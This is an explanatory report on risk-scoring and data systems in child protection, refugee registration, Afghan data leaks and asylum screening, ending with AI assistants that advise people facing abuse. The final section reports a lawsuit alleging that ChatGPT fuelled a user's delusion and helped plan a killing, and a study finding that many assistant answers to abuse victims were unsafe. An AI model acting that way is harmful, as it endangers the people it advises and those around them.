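Children who have been in foster care do worse than other children on many measures, but most were already struggling before they entered it. Economists have used the method from the Allegheny County hospital study, with investigators or judges in place of doctors, to separate the effect of removal from that of earlier problems. The results therefore apply only to borderline cases.

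The economist Joseph Doyle used this method in Illinois, where the agency assigned investigators by rotation. In *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007), Doyle looked at juvenile delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment, and found that borderline children, especially older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home. Doyle advised caution about these results because some of the estimates were implausibly large. In *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (2008), Doyle found that removal made borderline children two to three times as likely to enter the criminal justice system as adults.

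The same method produced the opposite result in Michigan, where *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2022) found that foster care made children in borderline cases safer and improved their education. The gains came after the children had left care, when most were back with their birth parents, so the parents had probably changed in the meantime. A companion study, *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022), found that placement substantially reduced arrests, convictions and imprisonment in adulthood.

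The most worrying results come from Sweden, where Helénsdotter (2025), in *Surviving Childhood*, built a data set of 26,579 cases from transcribed court documents and compared judges who differed in how readily they ordered removal. Children in borderline cases were much more likely to die if a court removed them. Most of the additional deaths were suicides, and they happened while the children were still in care. Removal also led to more crime and mental illness.

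There are several plausible reasons why the studies disagree:

- Age: about 61 percent of the borderline children in Michigan were 10 or younger, whereas in Illinois the harm was greatest among older children. A teenager may find it harder to settle with a new family, and has more chance to get into trouble there.
- Length of stay: in Michigan most children went home and benefited afterwards. A child who stays in care for years can't benefit from a parent's recovery in the same way.
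- Quality of care: Stockholm University's *New Report*, on a research review by the economist Matthew Lindquist, says that better care reduces later crime and that foster families are preferable to institutions.
- Place: as with hospital stays, borderline cases are less dangerous where agencies act readily, so removal has less to offer the children there.

Nobody has tested these explanations against one another, and the studies cover different decades. Helénsdotter studied only compulsory removals, and says in *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024) that the results could be very different for voluntary placements and don't mean that Sweden should stop court-ordered care.

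An agency therefore can't assume that removing a child in a borderline case will help or harm the child. It would need evidence from its own courts and foster homes about children of the relevant age, and a tool that predicts removal can't provide that evidence.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The trial by Grimon and Mills is the strongest evidence on what happens when child protection workers can see a score. It ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest reports and decided which to investigate. The researchers randomized whether the team could see a household's scores, and each household kept its assignment if it was reported again.

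The tool used a model trained on about 500,000 past cases to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The model had no data on race, ethnicity or disability, and it didn't use the new allegation. After the team heard the allegation read out, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores. The team could ignore them, but its notes recorded a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Investigators who later visited the families didn't have access to the tool.

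The researchers then searched statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The children whose scores were available had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This result is uncertain (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a reduction of more than 40 percent. All six types of hospital visit chosen in advance were less common among these children, though no single reduction was significant at the 5 percent level. An index combining the six improved significantly (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified the index in advance.

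The biggest change was in the share of children in the worst 1 percent on the index, which was 60 percent lower in the group with scores. This comparison was also unplanned, but it fits with the other results. Families didn't seem to be avoiding hospitals, since total visits didn't fall significantly.

Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see the scores. Seeing the scores didn't lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They did choose different children, but mostly for reasons other than a high score. The share of investigated families in which investigators found an injured child rose from 6 percent without the scores to about 11 percent with them. Among the children the teams decided not to investigate, those whose scores they could see later came to less harm, although this difference was only marginally significant.

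The score barely changed how often workers investigated high-scoring children, but Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time in their notes. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Workers may also have considered whether another visit would help. The agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and one more investigation might have added little.

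The trial can't show whether the specific score mattered, since any number on the screen might have prompted workers to think about the family's history. A county that tells its staff to follow the score may therefore not get the same benefit.

### Would an automatic rule do better?

State law prevented the researchers from testing a group in which the software made the decisions, so they estimated what would have happened under a rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. When the rule matched the workers' decision, they used the actual outcome. For children whom only the workers had investigated, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For children who would have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of assumed benefits.

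Even with this generous treatment, the rule did no better than workers who could see the scores, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps; the difference was not statistically significant. The rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated on their own, without a greater reduction in harm.

The researchers also looked at a milder rule that would require workers to investigate everyone above a certain score. When teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom they chose not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1 when teams had the tool. Workers who could see the scores had apparently found most of the endangered children already, so forcing them to investigate the other high-scoring children would probably have added many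 visits without making children much safer. These are estimates from a model, and a real automatic system might also change how callers and families behave.

### What the trial leaves uncertain

The researchers found no effect on family separation, but the tool could have caused or prevented a substantial number of separations without the trial detecting it. Only 2 percent of the children were removed from home, and the researchers put their chance of detecting even a 15 percent change in removals at about one in five.

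The evidence on race is also thin. Among children with below-average scores, workers without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the gap largely disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. The result needs repeating in a county with more Black families.

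An earlier version of the paper reported that the tool had significantly narrowed gaps in children's health between disadvantaged groups and others. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in how the statistical software handled that test. The estimated reductions are still large, at 50 to 80 percent, but are no longer statistically significant. The trial is part of a research programme led by the tool's developers, though Grimon and Mills are economists at other universities and registered their plans in advance.

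Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where, because of a technical limitation, staff could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the scores reduced investigations of low-risk families, but this effect weakened over time. It had no effect on investigations of high-risk families. If the effects fade like this elsewhere, a 17-month trial may overstate the long-term benefit.

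### Removals and racial gaps in Allegheny County

Over half of Allegheny County's child protection reports involve a Black child, so its data are more useful for studying race. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the county began using the tool. Beforehand, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score, the gap was 6.4 points, and the tool cut it roughly in half. The change was greatest among the highest scores, where the software makes investigation the default and the screener's judgement counts for less.

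The gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. To allow for other changes over the same years, the researchers compared neglect reports with abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score. The estimate is so imprecise that the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to almost the entire gap.

A narrower gap doesn't mean that fewer Black children were removed from their families. The gap would also narrow if the county investigated and removed more white children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to the investigations. They count this as an improvement because fewer children whom screeners chose not to investigate ended up in foster care within six months. But that measure is sound only if the children whom courts remove need to be removed, which is one of the points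 critics dispute. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool for the county and still work with the county on other projects.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared removals of children in the 19 months before the county had any tool with removals from late 2019 to early 2021. Removals within six months of a neglect investigation fell by 2.7 percentage points. Removals after abuse reports, where the score played no part in screening, fell by 1.5 points. The tool therefore seems likely to account for at most the remaining 1.2 points, and perhaps for none of them. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effect from that of other policy changes in the county, or tell what would have happened without COVID-19.

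The county presents the results more confidently. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that "100%" of the racial gap in removals disappeared, but doesn't mark this result as statistically significant. It also cites a 73 percent reduction from an earlier draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which covered only families under investigation. It lists the Colorado trial's narrower health gaps as significant, though they no longer are. The evidence as a whole suggests that the tool made screening somewhat more even between Black and white families. It gives no sign that removals rose overall, but it is too weak to show that the tool reduced them.

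### Objections from parents and civil liberties groups

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR 2019), which campaigns against needless removals, calls such tools "poverty profiling" and says they produce huge numbers of false positives. In the Colorado figures, about 48 percent of children with the top score of 20 could expect removal within two years, compared with 14 percent at a score of 15. If a high score were treated as a prediction that a court would remove the child, it would be a false positive more often than not.

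A high score leads to an investigation, so the harm from unnecessary investigations matters. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children just above and just below the score at which investigation becomes the default. The two groups have almost the same risk, but children above the threshold are more likely to get a visit. Over the next two months, those children had fewer injuries and more preventive health care. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail, which separates a family without any order from a child protection court. The findings support investigating these families, but they also show a harm that a count of foster placements would miss.

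*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by American Civil Liberties Union researchers and colleagues, argues that technical choices in the Allegheny tool are policy choices. For example, using the highest score in the household makes a whole family look as risky as its riskiest member. Records of old contact with jail or mental health services can also count against parents who have no way to erase them.

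Disabled parents have similar fears. In 2023 the Associated Press (AP) reported on Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a Pittsburgh couple with disabilities whose baby daughter was placed in foster care after hospital treatment for dehydration. They and their lawyer wondered whether the county's scoring tool had counted their disabilities against them. The AP also reported that the tool had used data connected with disability and that the US Justice Department was examining complaints about it. The county responded that parents with disabilities may need additional support. That may be true, but parents who need support could reasonably object to being investigated instead.

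The county also points out that staff make every decision and that an independent ethics review found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. But forecasting removals more accurately doesn't answer the complaint about what the tool predicts, which comes from parents who think the courts remove too many children like theirs.

No published case, including the Hackneys', proves that a score caused a particular separation. To prove it, someone would need to know the family's score and show both that the screener would otherwise have closed the report and that the investigation led to the removal. Parents rarely have access to any of this information. Scores can change which homes investigators visit, so they have probably affected some removals. Nobody knows how many, or how many separations they prevented by steering investigators away from other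 families.

### Where agencies have adopted or dropped such tools

Some governments have abandoned prediction tools because of concerns like these. Oregon stopped using one after critics warned that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California dropped plans for another, partly over racial equity. Japan's Children and Families Agency postponed a system for advising whether to take children into temporary protective custody after officials judged about 60 of its 100 test results to be wrong, the Yomiuri Shimbun reported in March 2025. *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), an audit of a Danish decision-support tool for child protection, found that the tool gave inconsistent scores and treated children differently by age. The auditors advised against using it.

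The Markup reported in May 2025 that New York City's child welfare agency scores families who are already under investigation and gives those with high scores extra scrutiny. The agency uses the score at a later stage than Allegheny County does, closer to the decision to remove a child. The Colorado results are a poor guide to such a system because investigators in that trial never saw the scores.

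Research on tools used during investigations is less encouraging. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise two studies. One found that investigations of poorer families rose in some counties, while gaps between income groups narrowed in others. The other covered 121 counties and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions with poor families may have increased.

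Supporters still see a strong case for expansion. FREOPP, a US think tank, argues that staff must make life-altering judgements quickly from partial records, and that prediction strengthens their judgement without replacing it. The Colorado trial supports this view for tools that inform a team's discussion, but not for a tool that identifies families for an investigator to watch.

### Why parents hide problems

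Families can fear child protection even without a high score. Professionals such as teachers, doctors and police officers must by law report suspected maltreatment, and they made three-quarters of the reports in the Colorado county. A therapist may have the same duty, so a mother who tells one that she is struggling could be reported.

The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, for *Concealment and Constraint* (2019). Fear of being reported to child protective services rarely made them avoid doctors, schools or social services altogether. But they hid hardship, trouble at home and aspects of their parenting from people who might report them, and so missed out on help those same people could have offered. Attendance figures won't reveal this kind of deterrence from seeking help, because the mothers still keep their appointments.

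Fong's interviews show how fear changes what parents say, but they can't show how many children came to harm as a result. They are also about child protection in general, not software. A score could increase parents' fear if they learned that using public services adds to the records used to calculate it. A score could also reduce that fear if it led to fewer needless investigations and parents came to trust the agency more. No study has measured either effect.

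The rise in preventive care after investigations in Allegheny County is compatible with Fong. Those families had already come to the agency's attention, and an investigator may have told them to see a doctor. The figures don't include parents who kept quiet and were never investigated.

### Offering help before anyone makes a report

Allegheny County also uses a predictive model in Hello Baby, a programme that began in 2020 and offers support to all families with a newborn. The model helps to identify which families to offer the most intensive help. Parents can refuse the help and opt out of the scoring. Using a score to offer help is far less threatening than using it to send an investigator, although the idea of scoring babies caused a public dispute in New Zealand when officials proposed a study of newborns there.

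A mistaken score does less harm when it leads to a voluntary offer. If the model overrates a family's risk, the family gets an unneeded offer that it can turn down. If it underrates the risk, the family still has access to the basic support. The offer is also more useful to parents whose main problem is money or exhaustion, if they believe it is separate from child protection. Parents who suspect that a home visitor will report what she sees have the same reason to hide things as the mothers in Providence.

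Babies are a sensible group to start with, because a quarter of the children who first entered foster care in Allegheny County between 2018 and 2022 were under a year old. In *Hello Baby*, Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026) compared children born during the programme with those born earlier. They found strong statistical evidence of fewer investigations and fewer confirmed cases of maltreatment, but no change in the number of children entering foster care.

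The fall in investigations is promising, but there was no randomly chosen comparison group, and the programme started during the pandemic, when fewer people outside the home saw young children. Fewer investigations could mean that parents were coping better, or that fewer people noticed the parents who were struggling. Huhr and colleagues say the improvement must last before anyone can make a stronger claim about its cause. The use of foster care did not change, perhaps because the support did not reach the families in the most serious trouble, or because it reached them but was not enough to keep them together.

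## Refugee registers and screening that expose the people recorded

Refugees can seldom refuse registration, because they need the food and medical care that come with it, whereas parents in Allegheny County can turn down Hello Baby and opt out of its scoring. To decide who qualifies, an aid agency or a government records each person's identity, origin and relatives, and often why they fled. This record helps refugees as long as only the right staff can read it, but it also contains much of what a persecutor would need to find them.

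A host government may pass on refugees' records, an army may capture the office that holds them, or an official may send them to the wrong person. After that, nobody can reliably recover the records. Refugees can't change their fingerprints or irises as they could a password or an address. Rahman, in *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, recalls warning in 2017 that it would be virtually impossible to get rid of refugees' biometric data once an agency had shared it.

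### The Rohingya register

That warning was about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar. Since 2016, more than 800,000 have fled to Bangladesh from what Human Rights Watch calls crimes against humanity and acts of genocide. Myanmar effectively denies them citizenship, and most lack official papers proving they come from there.

In January 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh, and that June they began registering refugees together. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and recorded each family's place of origin and relatives abroad. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food, health care and other services. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* (2021) reports that 852,701 people were registered.

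Bangladesh also wanted the data to vet refugees for possible return, as it had agreed with Myanmar in November 2017. The vetting required details that Bangladesh's own earlier registration had not collected. By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, and Myanmar had agreed to take back about 42,000 people. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no part in drawing up these lists, but acknowledged that from 2019 they included data from the joint registration in non-digital form, such as images of thumbprints.

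The two organisations disagree about whether the refugees consented. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of them, and 23 said they had believed registration was only for the card, services and a headcount. The other man said a field officer did ask whether Myanmar could have his data, but he thought he would not get the card if he refused. One of the 23 learned from his receipt that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

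UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) gives a very different account, in which staff asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, explained the choice in the refugees' own languages and confirmed each family's answer at least twice. It says that families who refused still got the same services. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority agreed, but did not say how many refused.

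Bangladesh sent Myanmar almost as many names as there were people on the register, which suggests that either nearly everyone consented or Bangladesh also sent the names of people who had refused. The comparison is rough, because the earliest lists did not come from the joint registration. Near-universal consent is possible, since many refugees hoped to go home one day, but it would be surprising, because refugees were protesting in the camps in late 2018, partly out of fear that the data would help to force them back.

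Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, Myanmar had cleared 21 for return, compared with about one in 20 of all the people on Bangladesh's lists. The sample is too small and unusual to show how often staff failed to ask for consent. UNHCR's public statements are better evidence that refugees were confused. In September 2018 one of its officials said on a Rohingya radio programme that the card had no association with repatriation, although the official did mention that Bangladesh would share limited information with Myanmar. In November another official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says it had always distinguished between checking who was eligible to return and actually returning anyone, and that Reuters left out the context. It also accepts that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees.

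UNHCR's policy requires a data protection impact assessment before it makes an agreement of this kind. Staff said they had not carried out a "full-fledged" one, though they had done several smaller risk assessments. According to Human Rights Watch, these apparently left out that Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in the 1970s and 1990s. That history mattered more to the refugees' safety than how securely the files were stored, because the danger came from a transfer that both governments intended.

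The documented harm is much smaller than the documented exposure. All 21 refugees whom Myanmar had cleared went into hiding in other camps because they feared a forced return. One said that security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if they didn't go. In November 2018 an aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to round people up and put them on buses. Twelve of the 21 had joined the lists in 2019, when Bangladesh was using data from the joint registration, so the registration may not explain why the other nine had to hide.

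By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm to refugees or their families. The evidence does not show that Myanmar used the data to arrest or attack anyone. But families who abandon their homes in fear have been harmed, even if nobody deports them. The exposure also grew more serious after the transfer, when Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. Even refugees who had willingly shared their data with the previous government now had to worry about a different one.

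Some of this information was collected for a good reason: a record of where a stateless family used to live could one day help them prove their right to go home. Human Rights Watch accepts that agencies need data for aid and voluntary returns, but recommends collecting the data for returns separately, with a strict barrier between the databases. Refugees could then get food without sharing any data with Myanmar, and decide about returning once it became a real possibility.

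### Biometric systems left in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, they captured government records. The Intercept reported that they had also seized handheld devices that the US military used to scan irises and fingerprints. The devices may not have been the main danger. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review investigation, explains that the devices gave only limited access to data, most of which was on secure servers elsewhere.

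The payroll system for the army and police was potentially a bigger problem. Rimmer (2025), in *The Independent Policy Review*, a study for the British government, describes about half a million records, each with at least 40 pieces of information, including the person's career, relatives, connections to tribal elders, and a number linking them to a biometric profile. Although the system was built to pay people rather than to protect them, it shows how a routine record can become a list of targets when a government falls.

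Reports of insurgents using biometrics predate the takeover. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* cites local journalists who reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were stopping buses, scanning the passengers and executing those they identified as members of the security forces. It isn't clear where the fighters got the data.

The evidence from after August 2021 is mixed. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* says the Taliban may have used the captured data in some cases. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* describes how the Taliban took a former commander's fingerprints and found no match. The Taliban may have been unable to search the main database, or he may not have been in it.

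The evidence about ordinary employment records is firmer. Rimmer cites Human Rights Watch research that found the Taliban used such records to identify former security personnel for arrest and execution between August and October 2021. It also documented more than 100 killings and enforced disappearances in four provinces, though the Taliban may have found many of these people in other ways. A name and a home address can be enough to find someone. Biometrics become more dangerous when that person has fled and is using another name, because a checkpoint scan can still identify them.

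### The British leak

Afghans who had worked with British forces could apply to move to Britain under the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy, but they had to describe the work that put them in danger. Their applications formed another list that could expose them.

In February 2022 a British Ministry of Defence official sent a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government to help establish which Afghan applicants were eligible. The spreadsheet seemed to cover about 150 applicants, but it also held hidden data from more than 18,500 other applications, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of a parliamentary inquiry. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook.

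Rimmer counts about 18,800 applicants, of whom the ministry had found more than 15,700 ineligible. Those rejected had taken the risk of identifying themselves and had received no protection. Some of the scheme's refusals were also wrong. EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach* reports that a review covering former members of Afghan specialist units overturned 884 refusals.

From September 2023, a court order known as a superinjunction banned any reporting of the leak or of the government's response. The order was meant to protect the people on the list by keeping the Taliban from learning that the list existed. A High Court judgment published by Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) quotes an earlier ruling that the order may have saved hundreds of people by giving them time to leave Afghanistan before the Taliban could kill or seriously hurt them.

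But the order also kept people on the list from learning that they were in danger. Rafi Hottak, a former interpreter, told MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025) that families could have taken precautions or fled to another country. He described an interpreter who knew nothing of the leak but had moved his father to Iran out of fear for his safety. An uncle moved into the family home in the father's place, and a few days later the Taliban raided it and killed the uncle. Hottak did not claim to know whether the leak had led to the raid.

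The order ended on 15 July 2025, and the ministry told people that day that they were affected, but not which of their details had leaked. Sara de Jong, a professor at the University of York who works with Afghan interpreters, said that people were advised to hide their social media profiles, which they would have needed to do nearly two years earlier.

The leak also helped some people reach safety. The ministry estimated that 7,355 people became eligible to move to Britain as a direct result, through a scheme it had created in secret. Some other eligible Afghans waited longer because these people were moved first. Rimmer suggests that the secret scheme and the superinjunction may have made the spreadsheet look more valuable to the Taliban than it was.

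### Did the leak cause reprisals?

The government ended the secrecy largely because of Rimmer's review. Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, found little evidence that the Taliban intended a campaign of retribution against former officials, and no clear evidence that they had the spreadsheet. Rimmer judged that they were more interested in people who opposed them now, and that they had so much data from the previous government that the spreadsheet was "highly unlikely" to be the one thing that prompted an attack.

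De Jong and Hottak told MPs that this last argument does not apply to everyone on the list. The Afghan government had held files on its own soldiers and police, but not on interpreters, drivers and mechanics who had worked directly for the British. Some had hidden their jobs even from close relatives. MPs questioned Rimmer in April 2026, in a second session of the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan data breach and resettlement schemes* (2026). He said he had not assessed the risk to each group separately because that was outside the scope of his review. This is a serious gap, because a leak was most dangerous for people the Taliban knew little about.

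Rimmer also told the MPs that only one of his interviewees, known as Person A, had described a deliberate campaign of killing. He looked for supporting evidence and found none. The secrecy made the search harder, because some interviewees did not know about the leak and he couldn't ask them about it freely.

Afghans affected by the leak describe much worse harm. The charity Refugee Legal Support and two universities surveyed 350 people, of whom 231 said the ministry had told them their data had leaked. Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* reports that 49 of the 231 said relatives or colleagues had been killed as a result. Forces News reports that 200 of the 231 described risks to themselves or threats to their families, from house searches to extreme violence. These answers are good evidence of fear and suffering, but respondents usually had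 no way of knowing how the Taliban had found someone, and more than one may have described the same death.

Nobody has proved that the leak led to a particular killing. Hottak, de Jong and David Williams, a Daily Mail journalist who learned of the leak in 2023, told MPs they couldn't establish this. Williams knew of people on the list who had since been punished, but the Taliban may already have been hunting them.

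The leak may have caused deaths even though no case has been proven. Suppose 10,000 people on a list are still in Afghanistan, and a leak raises each person's chance of being killed within a year from 0.3 to 0.5 percent. About 50 of them would be killed instead of 30, but nobody could tell which 20 would otherwise have lived. The Taliban may also have had other information in every case, so Rimmer could be right that the list was never the only reason for a killing. If the Taliban never got the spreadsheet, it may have caused no killings at all. Rimmer wrote that he could not rule out an additional threat.

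The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026) called the leak a "foreseeable systemic failure". According to AfghanEvac, the committee considered Rimmer's review coherent and independent, but declined to treat it as the final word because MPs had heard a wider range of evidence that the Taliban were still targeting people linked to Britain. The ministry had also exposed the email addresses of 245 applicants in September 2021, and Rahmati (2026), in *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time*, reported what was said to be the 50th leak in five years.

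### Estimating a young asylum seeker's age

The Rohingya register, the Afghan payroll and the British spreadsheet involved registration and data sharing, not risk prediction. In each case, accurate information reached, or might have reached, the wrong people. Screening software can also harm people by getting something wrong about them.

Many young asylum seekers have no reliable proof of age. If officials mistake a child for an adult, they may house the child with adult strangers, without the care and schooling that children receive. The opposite mistake may place an adult among children and put those children at risk. In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then Britain's minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament that facial age estimation was likely to be the most cost-effective way to help settle disputed ages. The software, trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, estimates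 a person's age from their face. The government hoped to introduce it during 2026 if further tests went well.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024 that the most accurate algorithm it had tested was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of photographs. An error of that size matters because most disputes concern people within a few years of 18. The table shows what it could mean if overestimates and underestimates were equally common and followed a bell curve. The figures are illustrative calculations and do not come from a trial with asylum seekers.

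| Treated as an adult if the estimate is at least | 17-year-olds treated as adults | 20-year-olds treated as children |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 30% |
| 21 | 15% | 60% |
| 25 | 2% | 90% |

A higher cut-off protects more children from being housed with adults, but it also places more adults with children. A more accurate algorithm would reduce both errors. The true rates could be better or worse than these, because an average over all ages may not apply to 17-year-olds. Hardship and a dangerous journey may also make a teenager look older.

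Without the software, border officials still judge age partly by appearance, and they make mistakes too. The software's estimate could help if it led them to question a hasty decision and arrange a full assessment, but it would do harm if they treated it as proof and stopped listening to a child who said it was wrong.

### Summarising and sorting asylum claims

Software can also affect what an official knows about a claim. The British Home Office has tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts. Its 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot.

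At these rates, summarizing 1,000 cases this way would save about 380 hours of work and produce about 90 faulty summaries. Not every fault would change a decision, but if a summary leaves out a threat or confuses two dates, an official may reject a true account as weak or inconsistent, and the person may be sent back to danger. If a summary makes a claim look stronger than it is, someone who doesn't qualify may receive protection. The first kind of error can be fatal, so an overall error rate is of little use without separate rates for the two kinds.

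The government argues that faster decisions reduce the backlog and that a human still decides each claim. Delay does hurt people waiting for protection. But the official can catch an omission only by reading the transcript, which uses up some of the time the summary saved. The pilot's 9 percent figure also can't show how often officials would notice such faults in ordinary work, because the Home Office had removed the faulty summaries.

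Software that sorts claims by likely outcome or complexity can also harm applicants by putting their claims in the wrong queue. An applicant whose difficult claim is put in a fast queue may have too little time to find evidence or a lawyer, while someone with a simple claim in a slow queue may wait months when they should already be safe. Officials may never discover that a difficult claim was rushed, because a refusal made without the missing evidence will look correct on file.

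### Forecasting displacement

Displacement forecasts usually concern whole populations, so they needn't expose anyone's identity. The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, uses a machine-learning model to estimate how many people will flee their homes because of conflict and other crises. In March 2025 the council forecast 6.7 million more displaced people worldwide by the end of 2026. Aid agencies can use such estimates to send food and tents before people arrive, and governments can use them to prepare housing and staff.

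If a displacement forecast is too low, families may arrive where there is no shelter, and if it is too high, money may go to the wrong place while people elsewhere get no help. Average accuracy can hide the most important error. Suppose a model is off by 5 percent in nine countries but underestimates displacement in a tenth by 80 percent because it fails to predict a sudden war. Its average error is 12.5 percent, which looks tolerable, but the agency is unprepared for the worst emergency.

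Even a correct forecast can do harm. If a government learns that 50,000 people are likely to reach its border next month, it can open reception centres or close the crossing. Closing it may trap people with those they are fleeing, or push them onto a more dangerous route. Fewer people will then arrive than the model predicted, which can make the crisis look milder than it is.

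## AI assistants that advise, alert or report

A conversation with an AI assistant can identify people, which a displacement forecast needn't do. A woman may reveal her fears, the name of the man she is afraid of and the day she plans to leave him, without meaning to report anything. The company that runs the assistant then holds information that could protect her or put her in more danger.

Police officers and social workers can interview several people and look around a home. An assistant usually has only one person's account, and it can't check that account or see who else reads the phone. A lawsuit over a North Carolina marriage illustrates the risk of relying on one side. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and then helped her plan to kill him. The suit's claims are only allegations. Daily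 Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police. Doubting every account would also do harm, as doubt did when Spanish police turned away a migrant woman whom VioGén later rated as high risk.

An assistant or its company can respond to suspected danger in several ways, and each informs different people.

| Action | Who learns of it | What they could do next |
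|---|---|---|
| Advise the user | The user, and anyone who reads her phone or notices what she changes | She may get safer, or an abuser may destroy evidence or attack her |
| Alert a relative or friend | The person alerted | Support the user, or question and punish her |
| Send the conversation to company staff | The reviewers | Dismiss it, close the account, send an alert or call the police |
| Contact an authority | The police, and usually the person they visit | Protect someone, or leave an angry man at home |

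### Advice that an abuser can notice

Suppose a woman's husband keeps mentioning things she has written only in private messages, and she asks an assistant how to remove spyware from her phone. It tells her to do a factory reset, and she does. Her husband stops receiving her messages and realises that she has found the spyware. If the spyware records the screen, he may also have read her conversation with the assistant. He now has the same motive to retaliate as if somebody had called the police, and the reset may have erased her evidence against him. A safer answer would suggest that she use a device he can't reach, such as a library computer, and plan for her safety before changing anything on the phone.

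*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested how well assistants handle questions like hers. The researchers collected 385 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, and put a sample of 193 to two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and to Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. The researchers told the general models that the user was a victim and that her safety came first, so someone who asked without explaining her situation might get worse advice.

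Two researchers graded 268 answers against guidance from organisations that support survivors. They graded GPT-4o on all 139 questions that seemed to come from victims, and the other three on 43 of those. They found that 81 percent of the answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and that 60 percent lacked critical safety warnings. The paper also gives a figure of 86 percent for imperfect answers, which probably includes answers whose only fault was a safety problem. The specialised chatbots did no better overall. The graders rated 54 percent of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, compared with 74 percent of Aimee's.

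Some of these faults were small, such as not mentioning that financial apps can help reveal phone tampering. Others were more serious. The researchers recorded 80 cases in which an answer failed to warn that making changes could lead to escalation. The models also suggested securing the home Wi-Fi, which is sensible against a stranger, when the abuser apparently lived there and could demand the new password.

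Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 survivors to rate answers. The survivors mentioned fear of escalation 72 times in their comments. One wrote that getting her own phone plan "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it". Even so, most participants felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice. Average confidence was highest for Aimee, the chatbot with the most unsafe answers. Participants were no more confident in answers the experts considered perfect than in the others, although there were only 22 perfect answers. Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether the help is safe, as was the gratitude of the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study.

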